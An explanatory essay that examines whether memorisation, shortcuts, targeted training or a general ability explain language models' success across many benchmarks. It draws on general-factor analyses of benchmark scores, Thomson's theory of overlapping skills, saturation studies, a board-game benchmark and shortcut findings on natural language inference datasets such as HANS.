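# Can memorisation and pattern matching explain AI success across many different benchmarks?

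## The argument from breadth and its rivals

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, score well on tests of law, mathematics, programming, science and many other subjects. The argument from breadth is that a narrow method would be unlikely to succeed on so many unrelated tests, so the models have a general ability. Critics answer that a model may have stored the answers, learned tricks that happen to work on the tests, or been trained on every type of task the tests contain.

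A language model is a neural network, a program with a very large number of adjustable numbers. It takes in a stretch of text and gives every word in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. During training, a second program repeatedly adjusts the network's numbers to raise the probability of the word that actually came next. The training data consists of web pages, books, video transcripts and, in later stages, conversations and computer code. A benchmark is a fixed collection of questions that researchers use to measure some ability, usually by the share of right answers. A held-out test uses questions that the developer has kept out of the training data. Questions from a public benchmark may be in the training data, because they may appear on web pages that developers collect.

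### The argument

The recent debate goes back to March 2023, when Sébastien Bubeck and colleagues published *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence*, a paper on early experiments with OpenAI's model GPT-4. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is a loose term for a system that can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can. The paper suggested that GPT-4 might count as an early version of AGI, but a writer in ACM Queue, a computing magazine, treated the idea as speculation.

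Three years later, Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) asked in a Nature comment, *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, and argued that the models of their day did. As Erika Johnson explains in an article for the University of California, the four authors define breadth as ability in several domains, such as mathematics, language, science and practical reasoning, and depth as strong performance within each. They sort the evidence into tiers, from basic literacy and adequate conversation, through olympiad gold medals and PhD-level problem solving in several fields, to revolutionary scientific breakthroughs. They judge that current models have reached all but the last tier, which few humans reach either.

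They judge whether an AI understands the way people judge each other, by conversation and problem-solving, without looking inside the head. In a passage reproduced in Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, they add that "no single test is definitive, but evidence accumulates."

Set out in steps, the argument from breadth runs like this:

1. Current models do well on tests in many fields that have little to do with each other.
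2. A method that suits only one kind of test would be unlikely to succeed on so many.
3. A general ability would make success on all of them likely.
4. Evidence supports the explanation that makes it more likely.

Conclusion: the test results support the view that the models have a general ability.

Here, a general ability is one that carries over to kinds of task the model was not trained on. That is less than Chen and colleagues claim, since a model could have such an ability and still fall well short of a human. Generality is also a matter of degree. In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) describe general intelligence as the ability to achieve a broad range of goals in a broad range of environments, and they deny that any single number could sum it up without arbitrary choices. (Whether models' scores rise and fall together, along what statisticians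 call a general factor, is a separate question.) They add that excellent performance on one type of task, such as an IQ test, does not justify assuming ability beyond it. The argument therefore needs many types of test that are really different from one another.

### Four explanations of a high score

Memorisation means that a model has stored a copy, or near copy, of a question or its solution. It depends on contamination, the presence of test questions or answers in the training data. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell gives the example of GPT-4 in *Jagged Intelligence* (The Yale Review, 2026). The model did exceptionally well on programming problems from before 2021, when its training data ended, and much worse on later ones.

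A model may also use a shortcut, a rule that gives right answers on a test without requiring the ability the test is meant to measure. Mitchell recalls a neural network from 2018 that classified photographs of skin lesions as benign or malignant with high accuracy. Photographs of malignant lesions often had a ruler in them, and the network relied partly on the ruler.

In targeted training, the developer deliberately collects training material for each type of task it wants the model to do well. The model may well then solve new questions of every practised type, but this training gives us no reason to expect it to do well on types the developer left out. A general ability would make a visible difference on those types.

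The explanations therefore predict different results on a new test. One useful kind is a control benchmark, a second test of the same ability that researchers use to check whether a gain on the first carries over.

| Explanation | Fresh questions for the same benchmark | Control benchmark | Type of task absent from training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | Score falls sharply | Score is low, unless those questions leaked too | Model fails |
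| Shortcut | Score holds while the telltale cue remains | Score falls if the cue is missing | Model fails, or succeeds by luck |
| Targeted training | Score holds | Score holds only if the developer covered that kind of question as well | Score falls |
| General ability | Score holds | Score holds | Score holds, at least in large part |

All four can be true at once of one model on one benchmark. Suppose a model gets 85 of a benchmark's 100 questions right. It answers 20 from memory, 30 by a shortcut and 35 by working them out. Someone then rewrites the questions, without making them harder, so that neither memory nor the shortcut helps. The new score will be between 35 and 85, because the model may be able to work out some of the 50 questions it first answered from memory or by the shortcut. If the new score is 60, then 25 of the original right answers depended on memory or the shortcut.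 The drop does not show that the model worked out the other 60 the first time, or that the original score was all memory, though people sometimes say so after a drop of this size.

### How much breadth is worth

A toy calculation shows what the argument from breadth needs. Suppose that a model passes ten different tests. With a general ability it would have had a 0.9 chance of passing each. With only a narrow method it would have had a 0.3 chance of passing each, independently from test to test. Each pass is then three times as likely given general ability, and all ten passes together are

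(0.9 / 0.3)¹⁰ = 3¹⁰ = 59,049

times as likely. A sceptic who started at odds of 1,000 to 1 against general ability ought to end up at about 59 to 1 in favour.

Suppose that the developer trained for all ten tests. A model without general ability then also has a 0.9 chance of passing each one, so the ratio is 1 for each test and 1 for all ten together. The ten passes therefore give the sceptic no evidence of general ability, though the model may still have it, and training on enough different things might even produce it. If the developer trained for seven of the ten tests, only the other three count as evidence, and the ratio is 3³, or 27.

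Outsiders seldom know what a developer trained for, and even a small suspicion that the training covered the tests greatly weakens the argument from breadth. Suppose the sceptic gives a 1 in 100 chance that, if the model has no general ability, its developer covered all ten tests, and otherwise applies the 0.3 figure. Nearly all the probability of ten passes without general ability now comes from that 1 in 100 chance, and the ratio drops from 59,049 to just under 100. Ninety more tests would not lift it above 100 if the same suspicion extends to them. The weight of breadth as evidence depends on independence, meaning that without a general ability, passing one test would not make passing the next more likely, and a long list of benchmarks does not establish this.

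Each failure divides the ratio by seven, because a failure has a 0.1 chance given general ability and a 0.7 chance given a narrow method. Six passes multiply the ratio by 729 and four failures divide it by 2,401, so together they favour the narrow method by about 3.3 to 1. As Mitchell observes, a company announcing a new model usually features the benchmarks on which the model beats its competitors. A reader who sees only the passes will therefore overrate them as evidence of general ability.

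Chilson and Schwitzgebel would object to treating failures so harshly. They expect artificial intelligence to be "strange intelligence", which combines superhuman insight with errors that few humans would make, so an odd failure on its own does not show a lack of general intelligence. Lowering the chance of a pass given general ability from 0.9 to 0.7 builds this into the calculation. Six passes and four failures then favour general ability by about 5.4 to 1, which reverses the earlier result. But the same change weakens the evidence from successes, since ten passes now favour general ability by only about 4,784 to 1, down from 59,049 to 1.

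### The critics' case

The best-known objection is that language models are "stochastic parrots", a phrase from *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021). In her slides, Bender, a linguist, describes a stochastic parrot as a system for "haphazardly stitching together linguistic forms" from its training data without any reference to meaning. The paper responded to a small version of the argument from breadth. Google's language model BERT had set records on GLUE, SQuAD and SWAG, which are benchmarks of language understanding or common sense. Other researchers had removed accidental cues from test data of this sort, and Bender and colleagues took the results to show that no understanding lay behind the scores. This is a warning that shortcuts can work on several benchmarks at once. However, these benchmarks all tested the reading of short English passages, so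 they were much less independent of each other than a bar exam and a programming contest are.

Bender and colleagues also had a theoretical reason, which is that a language pairs forms with meanings but the training text contains only the forms. Even if this is right, it does not predict a system's score, since a system with no access to meaning might still produce the right forms. A prediction requires the further claim that such a system will fail on problems unlike those in its training data. According to Johnson, Chen and colleagues set out to answer this stronger objection, that models merely recombine patterns from their training data and so must fail on truly new problems.

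Chen and colleagues deny that the models fail in that way. *Intelligenza umana e LLM*, a critical essay in Italian by Alfredo Vannacci, summarises their evidence, which includes new mathematical problems that models have solved and skills that transfer between distant fields. Chen and colleagues also write that "all intelligence, human or artificial, must extract structure from correlational data". If they are right, learning from statistics is not in itself a defect, and the dispute is then about how much structure a model extracts. The new problems are strong evidence against memorisation but weaker evidence against targeted training, because a problem that nobody has seen before can still belong to a type the model has practised thoroughly. Transfer between distant fields would be better evidence against targeted training, provided that the developer had not trained the model in both.

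Other critics dispute the rule that models deserve the same inference as people. Mitchell points out that exams for humans rest on unstated assumptions, including that the candidate has not memorised large portions of the internet. In humans, skill at one thing also often predicts skill at similar things, whereas Mitchell finds the abilities of language models "jagged", with excellent results on some problems and surprising failures on others like them. On this view, passing the bar exam is weaker evidence of ability for a model than for a law student.

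The philosopher Tim Maudlin makes a related point in a comment at Daily Nous. A shopper can usually tell at a glance that something in a grocery store is fruit. If she learned that many people had spent a lot of time making things that look like fruit, a glance would no longer be enough. Maudlin asks only that the inference take into account everything known about where the behaviour came from, which is not a special standard for machines. In the toy calculation, such background knowledge changes the chance that a model would pass without the ability.

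*Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated* is the long version of Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus's reply in Nature. They write that as the financial stakes of benchmarks have grown, developers have more often trained systems directly on benchmarks or on synthetic data that closely resemble them. Salvaggio (2026), in *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*, similarly calls it circular to use the same tests to build a system and to evaluate it. Quattrociocchi and colleagues give no figures for how common the practice is. Where it does occur, the ratio for that benchmark moves towards 1, which probably makes this the most damaging point anyone in the exchange has made against the argument from breadth. Quattrociocchi and colleagues conclude that benchmark performance, "even across many tasks", is not sufficient evidence of general intelligence.

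They also cite a 1964 experiment in which pigeons learned to tell photographs with people in them from photographs without, and then did so with photographs they had never seen. The birds had not merely memorised pictures, but the result gives no reason to think they could do anything else. The machine learning equivalent is shallow generalisation, where training improves a model's performance on unseen questions from the same benchmark but not on related benchmarks. A held-out test made of the same kind of question cannot show that the improvement is this narrow.

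Another of their examples seems less relevant. When language models and humans rated the reliability of news sources, they often agreed on the verdict but used different criteria, and the models were confident in cases where the humans held back. This is a good reason to doubt that the models judge as humans do, but it gives little reason to doubt that they have a general ability, which could work differently from a human's.

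Vannacci (2026), in *AI and the human mind*, a letter to Nature, argues that the comparison with humans fails because intelligence is the only available explanation for human behaviour, whereas statistical prediction of the next word is sufficient to explain a language model's. But next-word prediction is what the training rewards. A model could become good at it by storing text, learning shortcuts or acquiring a general ability, and we cannot tell from the objective which of these happened. Leon Bergen, one of the four authors Vannacci is answering, concedes in Johnson's article that "we do not understand why we were successful."

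The philosopher Edward Feser (2026) rejects the whole search for a best explanation. In *No, AI does not have human-level intelligence*, he holds that a computer's methods can only simulate intelligence, just as a stage magician's methods can only simulate magic, however good the show. This position concerns what intelligence is and is compatible with a simulation that passes every test, so it cannot help explain why a model passes one test and fails another.

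### What "pattern matching" rules out

Critics often say that the models are only "pattern matching". Whether this is a rival explanation to general ability depends on which patterns they mean. Asked how many eggs there are in 4 boxes of 6, a model might match the question's wording to a nearly identical training example about 5 boxes of 6 eggs. It might instead match the question's structure to any problem in which equal groups make up a total, such as rows of chairs or weeks of wages. A still more general pattern would cover every case in which one quantity is a multiple of another. A model that reliably spotted this pattern and acted on it would be as good at multiplication problems as someone who understands multiplication.

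At that level, saying that a model only matches patterns no longer conflicts with saying that it has a general ability. Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues (2026) make this point themselves in *LLMs are not stochastic parrots*, noting that if patterns at any level of abstraction count, then essentially everything in their paper is pattern matching. Without a limit on what counts as a pattern, the explanation fits every possible result, and there is no test the model should fail. If pattern matching means relying on similar wording, the model should fail when a problem is reworded, and if it means relying on similar structure, the model should fail when the structure is new.

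The claim that models only interpolate, filling in between training examples without going beyond them, has the same weakness. The claim came up repeatedly when Leiter Reports' *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?* (2026) invited readers of the philosophy blog to discuss the Nature article. One reader replied that interpolation is hard to define outside toy examples. A language model represents text in a space with very many dimensions, where virtually any new input lies outside the region enclosed by the training examples, so by that geometric standard the models extrapolate nearly all the time. Another reader thought that models do only interpolate, but that most of what humans do, including science, is interpolation too.

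Zimmerman and colleagues tested the "strong stochastic parrot hypothesis", which holds that surface regularities, such as which words tend to occur near which, can ultimately explain what a model writes. They described fictional languages in plain English to GPT-4o, OLMo, Llama, and Qwen (with and without its reasoning mode), and gave no examples of the desired output. The languages' rules combined rare features with features found in no known language. Familiar word sequences would often lead to a wrong answer. They collected 50 outputs from each set-up for each rule. For each rule they analysed, at least one model showed clear evidence of following it, though not always the same model. For most rules, most of the models did. On some difficult translation tasks, the output matched the answer key exactly.

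Performance varied considerably between models, and these are initial results from a subset of the planned rules. Zimmerman and colleagues claim only an existence proof, which is enough to refute a hypothesis about what such models can never do. Their experiment does little to rule out that the tasks resembled the training data in structure. Training text contains many grammar books, ciphers and puzzles in which someone states a rule and someone else applies it, so the tasks may have had a familiar form despite their new content. A critic can still argue this, but will then have to say which structures the training data contained and name a task that lies outside them.

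## Why scores on different benchmarks rise together

A new model usually beats its predecessor on almost every benchmark at once. When Google released Gemini 3, it published a table of nineteen varied benchmarks on which the model had the best results to date. In *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, notes that most of the differences between models run along a single dimension, even though the benchmarks ostensibly measure different things.

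Epoch AI also compared 17 benchmarks in pairs, using rank correlation. A correlation of 1 would mean that two benchmarks rank the models in exactly the same order, and 0 would mean that the order on one does not help predict the order on the other. The median correlation was 0.73 across all pairs, 0.79 for pairs in the same category, such as two maths tests, and 0.68 for pairs in different categories. The ranking on a maths test therefore predicts the ranking on a coding test almost as well as it predicts the ranking on another maths test.

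The joint rise in benchmark scores supports the argument from breadth if one ability lies behind all the scores. If the scores rise together for some other reason, the tests are not as independent as the argument assumes.

### The general factor

Principal component analysis is a standard way to summarise such correlations. An analyst makes a table with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark, then rescales the columns to have the same average and spread. The first component is the weighted sum of the scores that varies most from model to model. Each later component is the weighted sum that varies most among those uncorrelated with all the earlier ones, and together the components account for all the variation.

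Suppose there are only two benchmarks, one of maths and one of coding, with a correlation of 0.8. The first component is the sum of the two scores, and it accounts for (1 + 0.8)/2, or 90%, of the variation. The second is the difference between them, which accounts for the other 10%. Someone who knew only a model's total could estimate both scores fairly well, but wouldn't know whether the model was relatively better at maths or coding.

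For k benchmarks that all have the same correlation r with each other, the first component's share is (1 + (k − 1)r)/k. A large first component therefore just restates the fact that the correlations are high. If every correlation is positive, the first component also gives every benchmark a positive weight, whatever the cause of the correlations. This dominant dimension is the general factor. (Factor analysis, a related method, counts only the variation that benchmarks share and leaves out what is peculiar to each, so its percentages differ somewhat.)

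The idea comes from psychology. In 1904 Charles Spearman observed that people who do well on one kind of cognitive test tend to do well on others, and proposed a single variable, g, to explain it. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, distinguishes this well-established correlation from the claim that one mental capacity causes it, which psychologists still dispute. In human data, the first component, which is the weighted combination of test scores that captures the most variation, typically accounts for 40% to 60% of the total.

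Epoch AI found that the figure was about half for language models. It used benchmarks created since 2023 and models with at least eight scores. It filled each gap in the table with an estimate from the five nearest neighbours, which may make the scores look more alike than they are. The weights were all positive and fairly even, ranging from 0.30 for GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, to 0.19 for the hardest tier of a research mathematics benchmark.

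The second component was only slightly larger than random numbers would have produced. It gave positive weight to tasks where a model operates a computer or does office work, and negative weight to video, visual puzzles and the hardest mathematics. The five models that scored highest on it were all versions of Anthropic's Claude and the five lowest were all from OpenAI, so Epoch named it "Claudiness".

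Epoch AI also publishes the general factor as a number, the Epoch Capabilities Index. For each benchmark, Epoch fits an S-shaped curve that gives the expected score at each index value, which lets it compare models that have no benchmarks in common. The scale puts Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Epoch warns that if developers optimise a model for particular benchmarks, the index will overestimate it.

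Other analyses have found larger shares than Epoch did. *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2024) had the largest sample, with 591 models. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) and *One Capability or Many* (Zhu, 2026) both used scores from the leaderboard of Artificial Analysis, a company that runs every model through the same tests. Zhu counted each reasoning setting of a model as a separate configuration.

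| Analysis | Models | Benchmarks | Share of variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Those with at least 8 scores | Created since 2023 | About 50% |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | About 66% |
| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 | 10 | 75% |
| Zhu | 96 configurations | 12 | 79% |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 90% |

The formula above shows that the method adds little information beyond the correlations. Zhu's twelve benchmarks had an average correlation of 0.79, from which the formula predicts a share of 81%, close to the 79% in the table. According to Krakauer, Ilić and Gignac thought their factor resembled acquired knowledge and found little evidence of an ability to reason about new problems, so they proposed the term artificial general "achievement" instead of "intelligence".

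### Size and release date

Language models, unlike people who take an intelligence test, are successive versions of a product. A sample of models from 2019 to 2025 contains early ones that do badly on everything and late ones that do well on everything, which alone would produce high correlations between benchmark scores.

One remedy is to estimate the trend in each benchmark's scores over time, then analyse how far each model lies above or below it. When Krakauer did this, the first component's share fell from 90% to 77%. Zhu's version used factor analysis, and the general factor's share of the common variation fell from 74.5% to 59.6%. That drop of 14.9 points is very uncertain, with a 95% interval from a rise of about 5 points to a fall of about 33. On both estimates, a model that is above trend on one benchmark still tends to be above trend on others.

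Model size matters in much the same way. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) examines construct validity, or whether a test measures what its makers intend. Kearns analysed the scores of openly available models on difficult language and reasoning tasks, and found that the general factor seemed to be a stand-in for model size, meaning the number of adjustable values in the network. Zhu reports that removing the effect of size lowered the average correlation between tasks from 0.64 to 0.48. Kearns proposes a statistical model in which size influences several separate abilities, which in turn influence the scores, with some measurement error. This model fitted the data better than a plain factor model and predicted scores on unfamiliar tasks better than a model built on size.

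Size drives the factor, but that alone doesn't show why larger models score higher. A larger network may learn more general methods, but it can also store more answers. If the answers to every benchmark are in its training data, its scores will rise on all of them. Kearns hopes that many separate measurements will even out the faults of individual benchmarks, including contamination. This works if the faults are unrelated, but not if a developer has trained for all the tests.

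### Has the factor weakened?

Krakauer argues that the general factor strengthened and then began to break up when reasoning models arrived. These models, beginning with OpenAI's o1 in September 2024, write out their working at length before they answer. On four benchmarks of general knowledge, school maths, competition maths and short programs, the first component's share was 79% for models up to February 2023, 92% for the following year or so, 80% for the middle of 2024 and 64% from September 2024 on.

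The four periods contain three, eight, seven and four models. Four models can differ along at most three dimensions, so the share for the last period could not have been below a third even if the scores had been random, and one unusual model could change it a lot. Krakauer says the data are not enough to confirm a second factor. By the last period, top models were also close to the maximum score on several of these benchmarks, so the differences between them were small and chance could easily change their order. When Krakauer pools all the periods, the share is still 93%, but that figure depends heavily on the gap between old and new models. Zhu's 79%, from a July 2026 leaderboard, is better evidence that the factor persisted after reasoning models arrived.

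Krakauer also subtracts the general factor from the scores and finds that seven of the ten remaining correlations among five benchmarks are negative, which he interprets as specialisation that the factor had hidden. Most of the negative correlation follows from arithmetic. The five benchmarks have nearly equal weights in the factor, so subtracting it leaves each model with five scores that must add up to about zero. Five equally variable quantities that always add up to zero have an average correlation of exactly −0.25, and Krakauer's average is −0.24. The correlations that stay positive are more interesting. Competition maths still correlates with graduate-level science, and school maths with short programs, which could mean that hard reasoning and routine execution are partly separate abilities.

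### Deep and contingent explanations

Epoch AI describes two worlds that would both produce a general factor in benchmark scores. In the "deep" world, a single ability determines how well models do at seemingly unrelated tasks, and developers can only raise that ability. In the "contingent" world, the abilities are separate and each takes separate work to improve, but developers do all of that work because customers want models that do everything.

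Separate abilities can produce the same scores as a single general ability when developers who spend more on one subject also spend more on the others. Suppose three developers each train a model for maths, coding and law, and each unit of money spent on a subject adds ten points in that subject and none in the others. The first developer spends one unit on each subject, the second two and the third three, so their models score 10, 20 and 30 on every test. The correlation between any two tests is 1, and the first component accounts for all the variation, even though no ability depends on another. A single ability at levels 10, 20 and 30 would produce the same scores.

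Only uneven spending across skills would reveal the difference between the deep and contingent worlds, which is why Epoch is interested in Claudiness. Anthropic concentrated on coding and multi-step tasks, and its models were not exceptional at advanced mathematics. Epoch counts this as a bit of evidence for the contingent world. The result rules out the extreme deep world, in which nobody could produce a lopsided model. But a general ability with some specialised training on top would also produce a large first component and a small second one. Several of the most "Claude-y" models are also closely related, so they amount to fewer than five separate observations.

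Zhu looked for further structure by predicting scores on each of four benchmarks of paid professional work from the other eleven benchmarks. A simple average of those eleven explained 77% of the variation, and three factors explained 81%. The three factors predicted better than the average only with linear methods. They predicted worse with methods based on decision trees, which were less accurate overall. Benchmark scores probably contain more than one dimension, but the extra dimensions are small.

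Epoch finds it more suggestive that developers are investing heavily in specialised data, such as practice environments for particular industries. Developers would have to do this in the contingent world, but it might also be worthwhile in the deep world if training on one industry's tasks improved performance on many others.

AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, was superhuman at Go and could do nothing else. Early language models, by contrast, learned to predict fairly unselected web text and then overtook specialised systems on many language tasks. If today's models are more like AlphaGo than they appear, developers can still improve them on a wide range of tasks, but in Epoch's words every percentage point "must be paid for".

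### A general factor without a general ability

The British psychologist Godfrey Thomson showed in 1916 that a general factor can appear even if nobody has a general ability. Suppose there are N small skills, such as carrying a digit, reading a date or recalling a formula, and being good at one makes a model no more likely to be good at another. One test uses a fraction p₁ of the skills, chosen at random, and another uses a fraction p₂, also chosen at random. A model's score on a test is the sum of its levels in the skills the test uses.

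The two scores vary together only through the skills that both tests use, and on average there are p₁p₂N of these. Each score's own variance is proportional to the number of skills in its test, p₁N or p₂N. A correlation is the shared variation divided by the square root of the product of the two variances, so the expected correlation is approximately

p₁p₂N / √(p₁N × p₂N) = √(p₁p₂)

With 1,000 skills, a test that uses 400 and a test that uses 900 share about 360 skills, and their correlation is about 360/600, or 0.6. If ten tests each use half the skills, every pair has a correlation of about 0.5, and the first component accounts for (1 + 9 × 0.5)/10, or 55%, of the variation. This share is close to what Epoch found and within the usual range for human tests.

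Thomson's theory also reproduces very closely the correlations that a general factor would produce. If a single factor is at work, the correlation between two tests is the product of each test's correlation with the factor. Thomson's √(p₁p₂) has the same form, since it equals √p₁ times √p₂. In his theory, the "factor" is the sum of an AI model's levels in all N skills, and a test that uses a fraction p of those skills has a correlation of √p with that sum. Bartholomew, Allerhand and Deary (2013), in *Measuring mental capacity*, therefore call the two theories "statistically indistinguishable", although they explain how the brain works in radically different ways.

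Tredoux (2025) replies that Thomson's model, closely examined, restates Spearman's ideas from another starting point, and that Thomson himself did not offer it as an accurate description of the mind. The reply is fair as history, but correlations still cannot distinguish between two theories that fit them equally well. *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence* also notes that it seems impossible to make a test that draws on only one skill, so some overlap is hard to avoid. Nearly every language model benchmark, for example, requires the model to read instructions and produce an answer in the right form.

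Overlap alone has trouble with the highest figures. Zhu's average correlation of 0.79 would require each test to use about 79% of all the skills there are, which is a lot for benchmarks as varied as scientific coding and customer service. But the skills need only be very slightly related to make up the difference. Take two tests that use 400 skills each and share none, and let every pair of skills have a correlation of 0.01, far too small to notice in any one pair. The tests then have a correlation of

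(400 × 400 × 0.01) / (400 + 400 × 399 × 0.01) = 1,600 / 1,996 ≈ 0.80

The slight correlation could come from a general ability that helps a little with everything. It could equally come from larger networks, more training data or bigger budgets, any of which would improve all the skills a little.

The skills in Thomson's theory can be reused across tests, unlike memorised answers. An AI model that has many of them could pass a new test by combining them in a new way, provided that the test needs no skill outside the pool. His theory therefore only partly weakens the argument from breadth. It means that the general factor is not evidence for a single ability, but a large enough stock of reusable skills might still produce much of what people expect from a single ability.

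### Do secret questions make a difference?

If memorised answers explained much of the common rise, benchmarks with secret questions should differ from public ones. In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) studied saturation, the point at which a benchmark no longer separates the best models. They rated 29 of 60 benchmarks as highly saturated and found no meaningful difference between those with secret questions and those with public ones.

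This is only weak evidence that memorisation matters little. A model cannot have stored questions it never saw, but only four of the 60 benchmarks were private. If two of the four were highly saturated, about the same proportion as in the whole set, the 95% interval for the share of all private benchmarks that are highly saturated would run from about 7% to 93%. Even if none of the four had been highly saturated, there would have been a 7% probability of getting that result by chance if private and public benchmarks did not differ.

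The saturation index is also poorly suited to this question. Akhtar and colleagues divide the gap between the best and fifth-best scores by the estimated uncertainty of that gap to get R, then compute e^(−R²). The index is therefore close to 1 when the top five models have similar scores. To stop very large benchmarks from dominating, they estimate uncertainty using the square root of the number of questions, so 10,000 questions count as 100. If the best model scores 90% and the fifth 88% on a benchmark of that size, R is about 0.45 and the index is about 0.8, which is high. The index would be the same if those scores were 12% and 10%.

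A public benchmark would look saturated on the index if all five models had memorised it, and so would a private one if all five had solved it without memorisation. A benchmark that all five failed would look saturated too. The index also does not measure how quickly scores rose. Akhtar and colleagues suggest that repeated exposure to a fixed format encourages developers to optimise for it even without a leak. Comparing public and private benchmarks therefore does little to rule out memorisation and even less to rule out targeted training.

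### Looking for an unusual test

Epoch AI proposes a more direct way to tell the deep and contingent worlds apart, which is to find an uncontaminated benchmark that measures something unusual and check whether scores on it follow the general factor. They should in the deep world, but in the contingent world the link should be weak or absent, because no developer would have paid for the ability. Epoch says this would be difficult because outsiders don't know what was in the training data, so they can't be sure what is unusual for a model. It adds that benchmarks on which the top models do badly tend to attract more attention, which would bias the choice.

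A study by Haznitrama and colleagues bears on Epoch's proposal, though they did not design it for that purpose. They adapted three tests that psychologists use on people. In one, a model completes a grid of patterns. In another, it searches boxes for hidden tokens without repeating itself, and in the third it sorts cards by a rule that changes without notice. Models' combined scores on these tests had a correlation of 0.86 with their average scores on eleven standard benchmarks. This fits the deep world, but the study covered only ten models, so the true correlation could be anywhere from about 0.5 to 0.97. The tests are also famous in psychology, so their format is unlikely to be new to a model trained on the web.

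Scores on the picture version of the pattern grids correlated only weakly (0.09) with the same average. Models did worse with images than with text on all three tests, so the low correlation may reflect how well each model reads a picture more than how well it reasons.

Epoch's own closest attempt is a benchmark built on *Earthborne Rangers*, a fairly obscure board game. A model plays the opening part of the game ten times and takes notes, and its score is the number of objectives, out of 21, that it completes in the better of its last two playthroughs. Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026) reported in July that the leading models scored far below an expert's 20 and did not improve as they played. Epoch took this as evidence that models "remain fairly limited by their training distributions". Low scores alone do not count against the deep world, because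 a hard test can still rank models in the order that the general factor predicts. The more relevant result is that GPT-5.2 seemed about as good at the game as the newer GPT-5.5, although Epoch called its estimates noisy.

Scores have since risen. Epoch AI's *EBR-bench update* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra got a perfect score on more than half of its attempts by exploiting one overpowered card. The best human player had used the same card, and earlier models had played it without discovering how much it could do. Epoch then banned the card because it let players skip much of the planning the benchmark was meant to measure. Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)* reports that frontier models have, on average, performed better than the median human since Astra's release. Some models have also begun to learn from practice. In one setting, Claude Opus 5.5 reached five more objectives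 with ten playthroughs than with two.

In the deep world, we would expect a jump like this on an obscure game. But Epoch noted in July that focused training could plausibly raise scores on this and similar games, and outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI did any. Epoch now plots each model's score on the game against the score predicted by Epoch's capabilities index, which is very nearly the test it proposed, but it has not published a correlation for the plot. The correlation would need to come from models released within a few months of each other, because over several years newer models score higher on almost any test, which makes almost any two tests correlate.

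## A language test that models passed by shortcuts

Between 2018 and 2020, shortcuts became a standard explanation for high benchmark scores, largely because of a task called natural language inference. A system reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the hypothesis follows from the premise, contradicts it, or is neutral. If the premise is "Two dogs are running through a field", then "There are animals outdoors" follows, and "The pets are sitting on a couch" contradicts the premise. "Some puppies are running to catch a stick" is neutral, because it may or may not be true.

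A person has to understand both sentences to do this reliably, so the task looked like a good test of language understanding. By 2018 a system called DIIN was right on 86.5% of the test pairs in SNLI, a large dataset for the task.

### Right answers without the premise

To build SNLI and a later dataset, MNLI, researchers showed online workers a premise and had them write one hypothesis of each kind. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (2018), Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues trained a simple text classifier to label the hypotheses without their premises. It was right on 67% of SNLI and about 53% of MNLI, while always giving the most common answer would have been right about 35% of the time.

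The classifier had learned the workers' habits. Workers often wrote a contradiction by adding a word such as "nobody", "no" or "never". "Cat" was also a sign of contradiction, probably because so many premises described dogs. Workers tended to write a hypothesis that followed from the premise by replacing a specific word with a general one, such as "dog" with "animal". They often wrote a neutral one by adding a purpose, which made the sentence longer. Researchers call these accidental cues annotation artefacts. Some may come from the example about the two dogs in the workers' instructions.

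To test whether better systems used the same cues as the classifier, Gururangan and colleagues divided the test pairs into easy ones, which the classifier got right, and hard ones, which it got wrong. DIIN, one of these systems, scored 93.4% on the easy SNLI pairs and 72.7% on the hard ones. They concluded that such systems relied heavily on artefacts. But a system that used only the classifier's cues would have scored close to zero on the hard pairs, so DIIN must have had some other way of finding the answer, which could have been real inference or a different shortcut.

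### Word overlap

McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, suspected that models used one such shortcut, answering "yes" whenever every word of the hypothesis also appears in the premise. This gives the right answer for the premise "The judge was paid by the actor" and the hypothesis "The actor paid the judge". But it also gives "yes" for the premise "The doctor was paid by the actor" and the hypothesis "The doctor paid the actor", which is wrong because the actor paid the doctor.

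Ordinary test data contains few pairs for which the overlap rule gives the wrong answer, so a system can score well whether it follows the rule or works out what the sentences mean. McCoy and colleagues therefore built HANS, a set of 30,000 pairs made from sentence templates. The overlap rule gives the right answer for half of them. HANS also covers two narrower versions of the rule.

They tested four systems, including BERT, which they had trained further on MNLI. BERT scored 84% on the ordinary MNLI test. Its scores on HANS, where guessing would give 50%, were very uneven:

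| Rule for answering "yes" | Example where the rule misleads | BERT where the rule is right | BERT where the rule misleads |
|---|---|---|---|
| All words of the hypothesis are in the premise | The doctor was paid by the actor. → The doctor paid the actor. | 95% | 16% |
| The hypothesis is an unbroken stretch of the premise | The doctor near the actor danced. → The actor danced. | 99% | 4% |
| The hypothesis is a complete grammatical unit of the premise | If the artist slept, the actor ran. → The artist slept. | 98% | 16% |

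On passive sentences like the one about the doctor, BERT scored 100% when the hypothesis followed from the sentence and 0% when it did not, so it was answering "yes" to essentially all of them. A newly trained BERT in *UNMASK* (2026) showed a similar weakness, scoring 84.6% on MNLI, 52.4% on HANS as a whole and 9.5% on the pairs where word overlap misleads.

People also find HANS harder than MNLI, but their errors differ from the models'. Three linguists averaged 97%, while online workers averaged 76%. The online workers did about equally well whether the right answer was "yes" or "no", which suggests that word overlap did not mislead them.

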